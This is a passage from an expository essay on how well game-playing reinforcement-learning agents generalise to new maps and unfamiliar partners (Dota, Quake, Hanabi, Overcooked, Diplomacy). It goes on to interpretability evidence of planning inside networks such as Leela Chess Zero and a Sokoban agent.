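The FTW agents' skill carried over to the new maps of the Quake tournament, whereas the Atari agents' performance collapsed in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. This may be because only the FTW agents had trained on changing maps. Winning on new maps of a familiar kind requires only what Chollet calls local generalization, and it does not rule out every shortcut. Blüml and colleagues note that agents trained on automatically generated levels can still learn to rely on a misleading cue, since the cue may be present in every level.

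OpenAI also varied the games that OpenAI Five trained on, randomising the heroes on each team, their starting gold and strength, and the items they bought. During the ten months of training, the game's publisher released three major updates with new items, new abilities and changes to the map. Berner and colleagues report that after such updates "the old policy played well enough in the new environment" to adapt smoothly. The last version change came eight days before the match with OG.

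This is better evidence of flexibility than anything in the Atari results. But training resumed immediately after each update, so we can't tell from the later wins how much skill the program would have kept without more training. OpenAI also used a set of techniques it called "surgery" to preserve that skill. For example, when the network received a new kind of input, engineers set the connections from that input to zero, so the network behaved exactly as before until it learned to use the new information through training.

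Larger changes to what the program could do needed more care. At first, a script decided when to use buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. When OpenAI abruptly handed this decision to the network, the network used buyback badly. The program then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped. OpenAI solved the problem by introducing such changes gradually, starting with a small share of the training games.

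New heroes were harder still. Training slowed very little when OpenAI went from 5 heroes to 18, but progress was too slow in the trial with up to 25. OpenAI also dropped one hero, Lich, after an update changed his abilities significantly. Someone who already understands gold, map control and team fights should need to learn only how a new hero differs, so the slow progress suggests that some of the program's skill was tied to particular heroes. But OpenAI pointed out that a person would also struggle to learn a new hero while everyone else had mastered theirs.

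Training on earlier versions of the game could even limit how well a program played. After the match, OpenAI trained a second program from scratch on the final version. It used about a fifth as much computation as the first and won more than 98 per cent of their games. The first program had kept its skill through every update, but it had levelled off below what the second could reach.

### Shortcut or unfamiliar input

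When a program plays worse after a small change to the game, there are two possible explanations. It may have relied on a shortcut that the change removed, as in Pong, in which case its original wins were never evidence that it had learned the concept. Or it may have learned the concept but be unable to apply it, because the altered game produces inputs so unlike those in training that the network's output goes wrong. A chess player might struggle in a similar way with pieces of an unfamiliar design.

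Unfamiliar input alone can lower performance. In *Physical Atari* (2026), agents learned six games by operating a robotic game controller for six hours. The researchers then moved the trained agents to a second copy of the device. Performance fell in all six games, most where timing mattered, even though the games had not changed. Some of the losses in HackAtari may have a similarly mundane cause.

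When HackAtari coloured all the blocks in Breakout red, the PPO agent's score stayed about the same, at 413 compared with 391. When it coloured the paddle and ball red, the score fell to 4. Both screens were new to the agent, so novelty alone cannot explain the difference. The agent probably could no longer pick out the paddle or the ball. Since object-centred agents cope with new colours, this is better seen as a failure of perception than of strategy.

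Another approach is to give agents the same information in a different form. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained some agents on each object's position on the screen and others on its position relative to the player's character. The table shows how much performance each group lost under a slight shift of the whole picture and under HackAtari's variations.

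| Agent | Loss after shifting the picture | Loss on HackAtari variations |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, screen positions | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 1% | 4% |
| Simpler network, screen positions | 44% | 62% |
| Simpler network, relative positions | 5% | 7% |
| Network that sees pixels | 88% | 7% |

A shift leaves relative positions exactly as they were, so the agents that used them received the same input as before. Their stability comes from the designers' choice of input and is not a discovery the agents made. Still, the results show that much of a drop can depend on how an agent receives information. The pixel agent looks robust in one column and nearly useless in the other, so no single alteration can measure a program's flexibility. (Its 7 per cent loss is not comparable with the larger losses in the 2025 study, because Derstroff and colleagues used other games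 and measured losses from the lowest possible score.)

The most informative test would predict the specific mistake an agent makes. If a Pong agent locates the ball by watching the opponent, then placing the opponent at the wrong height should send the agent's paddle to the corresponding wrong height. If the agent were only confused by unfamiliar input, there would be no reason to expect that error over any other. HackAtari comes close to this test by freezing the opponent, but a drop in score doesn't show where the paddle went.

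Quick recovery with further training suggests that most of an agent's skill was intact. In *Physical Atari*, agents that continued to learn on the second device improved in both games tested. The evidence is stronger if the agent then handles other changes of the same kind without more practice. KataGo could not do this. It learned to defend against the rings it had encountered but still lost to new ones.

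## Play with unfamiliar partners

A new teammate changes a game even when the rules stay the same. OpenAI Five, a team of five copies of one network, beat professional teams, but copies of a network can work well together without being able to work with other teammates.

### How copies coordinate

If the Dota network had learned that the healthiest hero should enter a fight first and the others should follow, each of its five copies would pick the same hero, because they all receive nearly the same information. The team would then attack in order without any copy having to infer what another intended to do. Training only has to find one function whose five outputs fit together.

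The copies also share information inside the network. Berner and colleagues describe a "cross-hero pool", a step that compares a quarter of the processed input across all five copies and passes the largest values to each of them. A detail that appears in only one hero's input can reach the other four through this link, which a human teammate lacks.

The team spirit setting also shaped how the copies worked together. If ρ is what a hero has earned itself, ρ̄ is the team's average and τ is the setting, the hero receives

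r = (1 − τ)·ρ + τ·ρ̄.

When one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, a team spirit of 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and each of the others 0.06. A team spirit of 1 gives all five heroes 0.2. OpenAI kept the setting low at first because heroes take less time to learn to fight when their rewards depend mostly on their own actions.

Shared rewards can produce behaviour that looks generous. A hero loses 1 point when it dies. With a team spirit of 0, where rewards are not shared, a hero that dies to save a teammate takes the whole penalty and would have lost nothing if the teammate had died instead. With a team spirit of 1, where rewards are fully shared, either death takes 0.2 points from every hero, so training favours sacrificing whichever hero the team needs less. The network can learn this without modelling what a teammate wants or knows. But the habit may depend on teammates that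 act like copies of the network, and it never trained with any others.

### People and programs on the same team

The FTW agents had practised with more varied teammates, and some teams in the Quake tournament paired an agent with a person. No pair of humans beat a pair of agents, but Jaderberg and colleagues put a mixed team's chance of doing so at 5 per cent. They base their claim that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates on this figure.

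Individual skill explains the result equally well. To rate the players, the researchers assumed that a team's Elo rating is the sum of its members' ratings. The mixed team's 5 per cent chance of winning means odds of 1 to 19. If a second human of the same strength replaces the agent on that team, the rating gap doubles and the odds are squared, to 1 to 361. Two humans should therefore win about 0.3 per cent of games, and would probably win none in a small tournament. The results fit this formula even though it has no term for how well two players work together. At most, they suggest that the human and the agent did not seriously hinder each other.

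There is even less evidence for OpenAI Five's cooperative mode. In a show match at the event where the program beat OG, Sheever and Blitz played against Capitalist and ODPixel, with the program controlling the remaining heroes on both teams. Both teams had the same help, so the result does not measure how good a teammate the program was. OpenAI quoted Sheever, who said that one of the program's heroes "gave his life for me" and "believed in me". OpenAI's testers also said they felt supported and enjoyed the games. OpenAI's announcement gives no win rates for mixed teams.

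One would also expect Sheever's story from a network trained with a high team spirit, whoever the teammate was. The program did keep playing sensibly with human teammates without any special training, which is some evidence of flexibility but does not show that it adjusted to them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, pointed out that in both Dota and capture the flag, mixed teams may have done well because of the program's individual ability.

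Research on the board game Diplomacy has separated the two more carefully. Seven players each command a European power just before the First World War. They negotiate in private, submit their orders and try to capture territories called supply centres. The powers start fairly equal, so players need allies, whom they may later betray. Meta's 2022 program Cicero combines a strategic model with a language model that writes its messages. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

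Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. They recorded the orders each player planned before negotiating and compared them with the orders the player finally gave. A request counted as persuasive if the other player dropped an earlier plan in order to carry it out. Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was a program.

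The researchers also ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers but only three could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained a power about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages, and the margin of error included zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. These games cannot show how much messages help with human players, since copies of Cicero may choose compatible moves without talking. Together with the human games, though, they indicate that Cicero won mainly through tactics, so its victories are poor evidence that it is persuasive.

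### Arbitrary conventions

Hanabi is a card game in which all players share one score, so a strong player cannot make up for a partnership that fails. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. They try to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The game ends after three misplayed cards.

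Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meanings. Two players could agree that "red" also means "play your newest card", though "yellow" would work just as well. A program that trains with a copy of itself settles on one such convention by chance, and may settle on a different one in another training run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" and an agent from a separate run that took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

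Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an even simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play learns to choose one of the nine, which is the best choice when its partner is a copy of itself. Two agents from separate runs will match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11 points. The 0.9-point lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out.

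Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together. Researchers usually measure it by comparing two scores. The self-play score is an agent's average with the partner it trained with, normally a copy of itself. The cross-play score is the average for pairs of agents from separate training runs. The table gives invented Hanabi scores for three runs of one training method.

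| First player | Partner from run A | Partner from run B | Partner from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Run B | 3 | 24 | 1 |
| Run C | 3 | 2 | 24 |

The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, 24. The cross-play score is the average of the other six cells, 15/6 = 2.5. Hu and colleagues measured similar scores, 23.97 and 2.52, for SAD, a leading method at the time. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that teams of agents from different runs scored only slightly above zero. All these agents had nonetheless mastered the game by the usual measure.

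Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes self-play so that arbitrary conventions stop working. In each training game, it shuffles the colour names separately for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A rule such as "red means play your newest card" then fails, and the agents have to find strategies that do not depend on particular colours. The next table compares averages from 12 agents for each method. Some of these agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

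| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four self-play scores are almost the same, so they don't reflect the very large differences in how the agents play with strangers. Other-Play also has limits, because researchers must tell it which features of the game are interchangeable, and agents can still invent conventions that survive the shuffling of those features, such as using every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

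### Hanabi with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without being told anything about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Misplayed cards ended 45 per cent of the Other-Play games early, compared with 85 per cent of the self-play games. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website.

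The self-play agent in this test scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, but it played badly with people. A high cross-play score may therefore show only that agents trained in the same way have learned the same habits, though a low score is still good evidence that an agent will fail with unfamiliar partners.

A good joint score also does not guarantee that people find an agent easy to work with. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared a learned Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. According to OpenGov Asia, the 29 participants did not know which partner they had in which game. Siu and colleagues found no statistical difference in the scores, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure and generally viewed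 the Other-Play agent negatively.

These ratings measure people's opinions of their partners, not the partners' ability to cooperate. They are still relevant because a team can reach the same score even when the human does most of the adapting. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 241 people and a range of agents. A team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures did, including how well the agent played with other AI agents.

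### Sharing a kitchen

Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen with a partner. In the simplified version that Carroll and colleagues built, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

The researchers trained some agents through self-play and others in a population, as DeepMind had done for Quake. A third group trained with a simple model that imitated recorded human play. Each of 60 online participants then played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model did better than both other kinds in three kitchens. In the remaining two, they did about as well as the better of the other kinds.

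In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually tried to go round in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of two pots and waited while their partner filled the other. Agents trained in a population made similar mistakes, so DeepMind's use of a population is not enough to show that the FTW agents could adapt to people. Human players learned to work around an agent's habits, which raised the self-play agents' scores, so a mixed team's score partly measures the human's flexibility.

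Carroll and colleagues explain why such problems stay hidden in competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected move usually helps the program. If a program chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, it may get 7 when a human opponent replies badly. In a cooperative game, an unexpected move by a partner can hurt the program. It might choose a move that earns 8 points if its partner makes the best reply but only 1 if the partner makes a different one. Wins over people therefore do not show that a program can cope with how people play.

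Planning did not solve the problem. In two kitchens, the researchers tested a program that calculated a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, and recalculated after seeing what its partner did. It scored very well with its own copy and much worse with a simulated human, largely because it planned for a partner who moved as efficiently as possible. The program could plan in the full sense, since it compared future consequences at every step, but it lacked a good prediction of what its partner would do.

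### Training in many kitchens

Each of these agents had trained in only one kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested that training on many layouts might teach agents more general ways of working together. Jha and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by training a single self-play agent on many automatically generated kitchens. Although the agent trained only with itself, it coordinated better with unfamiliar partners, including people.

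*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) showed a limit of this approach, using a game in which two agents score only when they stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained with varied goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with a new partner. Moving the goals in this game does not settle which one to choose, so each training run can still develop its own convention.

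Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the environment and the partner. They trained a set of self-play agents in many environments and then trained a new agent to work with all of them. They also trained the new agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. When both the goal positions and the partner were new, the new agent scored about twice as high as one trained with varied positions alone. In Overcooked, 73 people played short games with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score and the best ratings for adapting to its partner, although it had never trained in either kitchen.

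This is much better evidence of cooperation than any result from Dota or Quake, because the partners and kitchens were both new and the players depended on each other. But the skill is limited to making soup in familiar kinds of kitchens. It also came from deliberately varied training, so there is no reason to expect the same skill from self-play in one fixed game.

### Policies written by a language model

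OvercookedV2, which Gessler and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the game harder for strangers. Cooks see only part of the kitchen, the recipe varies, and sometimes only one cook knows it. In the simple "demo cook" layout, for example, one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts into a shared pot. Serving a wrong dish deducts 20 points, so scores can fall below zero.

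In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a description of the game, programming tools and two hours to write a policy as ordinary computer code. The model was told to write a policy that would work with independently written partners, but it could test its code only by letting it play with itself. During the final games, the code ran without further help from the model. The table compares policies by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with networks trained through self-play.

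| Layout | Self-play networks: own partner | Self-play networks: across runs | GPT-6 Astra: own partner | GPT-6 Astra: across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 198 | 191 |
| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 213 | 211 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 138 | 137 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 152 | 150 |
| Test-time coordination, simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | 155 |
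| Test-time coordination, wide | 194 | −30 | 214 | 177 |

In the two "grounded coordination" layouts, the self-play networks scored higher with their own partners than GPT-6 Astra's policies did, but scored below zero with partners from other runs. In the "test-time" layouts, partners have to agree on signals while they play. Some of the generated policies signal a convention, detect when the partner departs from it and try another. Chirra and colleagues could find these steps in the policies' readable code instead of inferring them from behaviour.

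Each policy is as narrow as a trained network, since it works only for the game it was written for. In Chollet's terms, it is a skill program, and any general ability to cooperate belongs to the language model that wrote it. Several results support this division. When told to maximise the self-play score instead, the stronger models wrote policies that did very well with their own copies but lost more when paired across runs. The same model could therefore produce a good or a bad partner, depending on its goal. The skill also did not come mainly from practice in the game. With a single attempt and no test games, GPT-6 Astra had a higher cross-play score than the strongest network trained by reinforcement learning in nine of ten games and layouts, although testing and revision usually improved its policies further.

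To check whether the model had read about these kitchens and their solutions, Chirra and colleagues asked models to name the six layouts, explain what made each one difficult and draw them. GPT-6 Astra named none and got no credit for its explanations or drawings. Two Claude models, from Anthropic, named all six, but no model drew a layout exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, in which GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 66 and 77 across runs, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play networks. These scores are stronger evidence than the recall test, because a model may use knowledge that it cannot recall when asked directly. General knowledge of Overcooked may still have helped, and Chirra and colleagues do not claim to have measured how much.

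Another concern is that separate runs of one model resemble copies, since they share the same training and perhaps the same habits. The researchers gave each run a differently worded prompt and also paired policies by different models. In every OvercookedV2 layout, these mixed pairs beat the best earlier cross-play score, though some did worse than either policy did with its own copy. The models come from different companies but have learned from much of the same human writing. That may partly explain why they cooperate, but the ability would still be real, because people also rely on shared background when they work with strangers.

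Hanabi can be used to test programs with partners from outside this group. One network trained by reinforcement learning averaged 24.43 across runs but only 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Policies by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 with the same bot. When the model received a written description of the conventions, the average rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. A self-play network cannot use such a description. Chirra and colleagues did not test the policies with live human partners, and they warn against treating the results as evidence that the policies coordinate effectively with people in the real world.

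## Signs of planning and concepts inside the networks

Networks trained by reinforcement learning have no readable code, unlike the policies that Chirra and colleagues studied. But researchers can still record a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns an observation into an action, and search them for information about the game.

Evidence of planning and concepts inside a network comes in three strengths. The weakest is that researchers can read some information from the activations. Stronger evidence is that when they change this information, the network's behaviour changes as predicted. The strongest is that the information reliably controls behaviour, even when something else in the network promotes a different action.

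### Reading concepts with probes

A probe is a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Jaderberg and colleagues trained one for each of their 200 yes-or-no facts about Quake, using the right answers from the game software. Each probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

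One of these facts was whether both flags were lying away from their bases. The probe scored 91 per cent on the FTW agent and 70 per cent on an agent trained through self-play. Each score is the chance that the probe rates a random moment when this was true above a random moment when it was false, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

Some of the information ended up in single neurons, the smallest units of the network. One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. After about 45,000 training games, this kind of information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it.

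The FTW agents therefore kept track of the state of the game, including earlier events. This would help a player who plans, but would help one who reacts to each situation from habit just as much.

McGrath and colleagues (2022) reported similar results for chess in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. They trained probes to predict concepts such as king safety and threats from AlphaZero's network, using hand-written formulas in the chess program Stockfish for the correct answers. The probes could predict many of these concepts, although AlphaZero had learned without human games.

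A probe can mislead if it computes a concept itself rather than detecting it in the network. AlphaZero's input contains the whole board, so a powerful enough probe could calculate from the board whether a king is in danger. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random parameters.

### Predicting what OpenAI Five will do

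Probing a network for the current state of a game gives only limited evidence of planning. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) tried to predict future events from the Dota program's memory. They concluded that the program planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

Their probes were small neural networks that received the memory of one hero's network and estimated how soon an event would happen, such as the team destroying a tower. The correct answer at step t was

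y_t = max(γ·y_{t+1}, x_t),

where x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The answer is 1 just before the event and shrinks the further away the event is. At about 7.5 steps a second, a minute is 450 steps, so a minute beforehand the answer is γ^450, or about 0.61. OpenAI Five trained on slices of play only 34 seconds long, which often ended before the event. In those cases, the researchers used the probe's own estimate at the end of the slice in place of the unknown future.

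The probe's predictions reached further ahead as OpenAI Five trained. In the first game against OG, the probe predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In the second game, it predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

A policy that only reacts could also produce these readings, even though they look like a plan that changes with circumstances. Suppose a policy follows the rule "if the team is healthy and the nearest enemy tower has no defenders, walk towards it". A healthy team near an undefended tower will usually destroy it within a minute, so a probe that can read health and positions from the memory can learn to predict the tower's fall, even though the policy never represents it. When a defender arrives, the rule no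 longer applies, and the probe's prediction changes too.

Raiman and colleagues' probes also predicted when the enemy would destroy one of the team's buildings and when a hero was likely to die. OpenAI Five was not planning these events, so its memory evidently contained information about the future that was unrelated to intentions.

Changing the program's memory could have distinguished between the two explanations. If the memory held a plan to attack the middle towers, replacing that part of it with a plan to attack the top ones should have sent the heroes to the top of the map. Raiman and colleagues did not run this experiment. They also did not compare their probes with others trained on the program's raw observations, which would have shown how much the memory added. The evidence about planning in Dota is therefore of the lowest grade, as is the evidence about concepts in Quake.

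### Changing one square in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a network with tree search. When they removed the search and used only the network's first choice of move, the program still reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares matter for a decision. In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead to the rook's move, the activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight's move.

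To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They first ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability it gave to the knight's move. They then made a "corrupted" board by changing one detail, here on h6, that affects which move is best. They ran the network on this board and copied its activations for one square in one layer. Finally, they ran the original puzzle again, pasted in the copied activations at that square and layer, and ran the remaining layers. If the knight's move became much less likely, that square had held information the decision depended on.

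A crude corruption of the board would disturb everything, so the researchers generated many small changes at random and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a smaller, weaker network. Such changes are more likely to matter for tactical reasons than because the board looks different.

In the early layers, only the altered square, h6, had much effect. In the middle layers the effect moved to h4, where the rook would land on the third move (counting each side's moves separately), and in the last layers to g6, where the knight would land on the first. The pattern held on average across 22,500 puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a reduction of 1.88 would cut a move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential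 of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

A second experiment traced how the information travels. Leela's network is a transformer, so it moves information between squares with attention heads. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much each square receives from every other. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce its probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

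Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, for example by linking squares that are a knight's move apart. When the third move was a rook move, for instance, the researchers blocked information from leaving the rook's landing square through the rook heads. Blocking the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

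A simple probe could read from Leela's network the square where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random parameters. This result means more than the successful probe of OpenAI Five did, because the patching results show that Leela's network uses information stored on that square rather than merely carrying it as a by-product of the position.

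The evidence covers a narrow range of positions. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only those that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and it may choose most ordinary moves without doing so. They followed only the winning line in each puzzle, so their results do not show that the network compares it with other lines.

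### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected Leela's first move in most types of puzzle. Probes recovered some information about the seventh move, though with low accuracy, and Cruz concluded that this was near the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

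Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves landed on the same square and found that the effects varied a great deal with the pattern. The fifth move mattered strongly in some five-move puzzles and hardly at all in others. The layer 12 head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved. Some heads also behaved differently depending on whether checkmate was near. Leela's network appears to have learned something like a set of related techniques, each suited to certain tactics, whereas a search program written by a person would apply the same procedure to all these cases.

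Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles with more than one promising line of play. When changes to the board interfered with the squares of one line, the network often switched to the other. This suggests that it considers alternatives, which planning requires. Patching the landing squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect, which is puzzling because choosing a move by its consequences should involve the reply. Probes could read information about the replies, so the network may use that information in a way that patching one square does not reveal.

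### Plans in an agent that never saw a search

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier program, which may partly explain its ability to look ahead. OpenAI Five and the FTW agents were not trained on search results, so a model-free agent is a better comparison for them.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Like OpenAI Five, the agent is a recurrent network, but it goes through three rounds of internal computation before each move. Guez and colleagues introduced this design in 2019 and found that extra rounds improved its play.

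Bush and colleagues call this planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

The researchers first guessed what a plan might look like in the network. For each square, it could record the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. The researchers let the agent play 3,000 levels and noted what it eventually did on each square. They then trained a probe to predict these answers from the 32 activations that belong to a single square in one layer. The probe had only 160 weights (32 activations times five answers), too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself. On 1,000 other levels, it did far better than a probe given the raw contents of the square.

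When the answers were drawn as arrows on the board, they formed connected paths from boxes to targets. While the agent computed, these paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first followed a short route that could not work and then changed to a longer one that could. In another, the agent switched a box to a different target. Nothing in Sokoban moves until the agent does, so when the arrows change between moves, the cause must be the network's own computation. OpenAI Five's predictions, by contrast, could have changed simply because the situation on the map was changing.

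Bush and colleagues then altered the activations that represented the plan, and as a result the agent formed and carried out different plans. No one ran this kind of test on OpenAI Five's memory.

A Sokoban agent of this type solved more levels when Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) let it run extra rounds of computation before its first move. The agent often wasted moves at the start of a level, even though every move reduced its reward. It wasted fewer when it had the extra rounds first, which suggests that it had been using those moves to gain time for computation. A policy that matched each board to a stored action would not benefit from the extra time. Bush and colleagues found that this benefit appeared during training at the same time as the internal plans.

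In a later study, *Path channels and plan extension kernels* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism. Some of the network's filters extend a path one square at a time. When two paths conflict, the strength of their activations helps determine which one the network keeps. The agent has no built-in search, but it predicts consequences, compares routes and acts on the result, so it is planning, at least in Sokoban.

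### A winning move that Leela discards

A network may find the right move but play a different one. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) examined how Leela's choice of move changes from layer to layer. They switched off all the layers after a given point and took the move from what the network had computed so far. In a tournament between these shortened networks, ratings rose from 351 with no layers to 2,268 with all of them, and almost half of the improvement came after layer 12.

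Progress on individual puzzles was less smooth. In some, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the complete network chose a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. In one, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows the probability of each of five moves at different depths in the network (numbered from 0), and Stockfish's evaluation of each move in pawns.

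| Black's move | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% | Forced mate |
| Queen takes h2 | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% | −8.7 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% | −4.9 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% | −4.9 |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% | −4.4 |

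The network gives the winning capture steadily more probability up to layer 12. The last two layers then shift most of the probability to quiet moves, and the network plays the queen to c8, which leaves Black in a losing position.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiment on this puzzle by setting the single attention weight in layer 12 to zero. The final probability of the capture fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so information about a later move was still raising it, and the capture had not come first merely because early layers tend to rank captures highly. Across the forgotten puzzles, probes could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved.

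Leela does the calculation needed to find the checkmate, but the result does not determine its move, so a player who saw only the moves would conclude that Leela had missed it. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance therefore applies within a single network.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safety was overriding the solutions. To measure it, they used Stockfish's hand-written formulas for concepts such as the safety of one's own king and the opponent's threats. If a move m changes a concept by Δc_m, and the network as read at layer ℓ gives that move the probability π_ℓ(m), the preference for the concept at that layer is

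Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m)·Δc_m,

summed over all legal moves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a layer gives 75 per cent to a move that improves king safety by 40 hundredths of a pawn, and 25 per cent to one that reduces it by 20. Its preference for king safety is then 30 − 5 = 25. Measured in this way, early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

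The researchers then tried to weaken this preference by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's activations while it runs. For positions from ordinary games, they calculated which change in the activations would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They averaged these changes into one pattern, which therefore contained no information about the puzzles. They scaled the pattern to half the average size of layer 13's activations, subtracted it at that layer, and let the last layer run as usual.

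The steered network found the winning move in about 6,200 (71.7 per cent) of 8,648 forgotten puzzles that the researchers had not used to choose the settings. The unsteered network had played a different move in each of those 6,200. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering fixed 519 failures but caused 129 new ones. Steering with random patterns helped much less.

These results are strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but some of the improvement may have another cause. Puzzles usually reward bold play, so steering the network away from caution should help even when it has not found the solution. Steering solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4 per cent of the forgotten ones. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles is what one would expect if steering often recovers a solution the network had already found.

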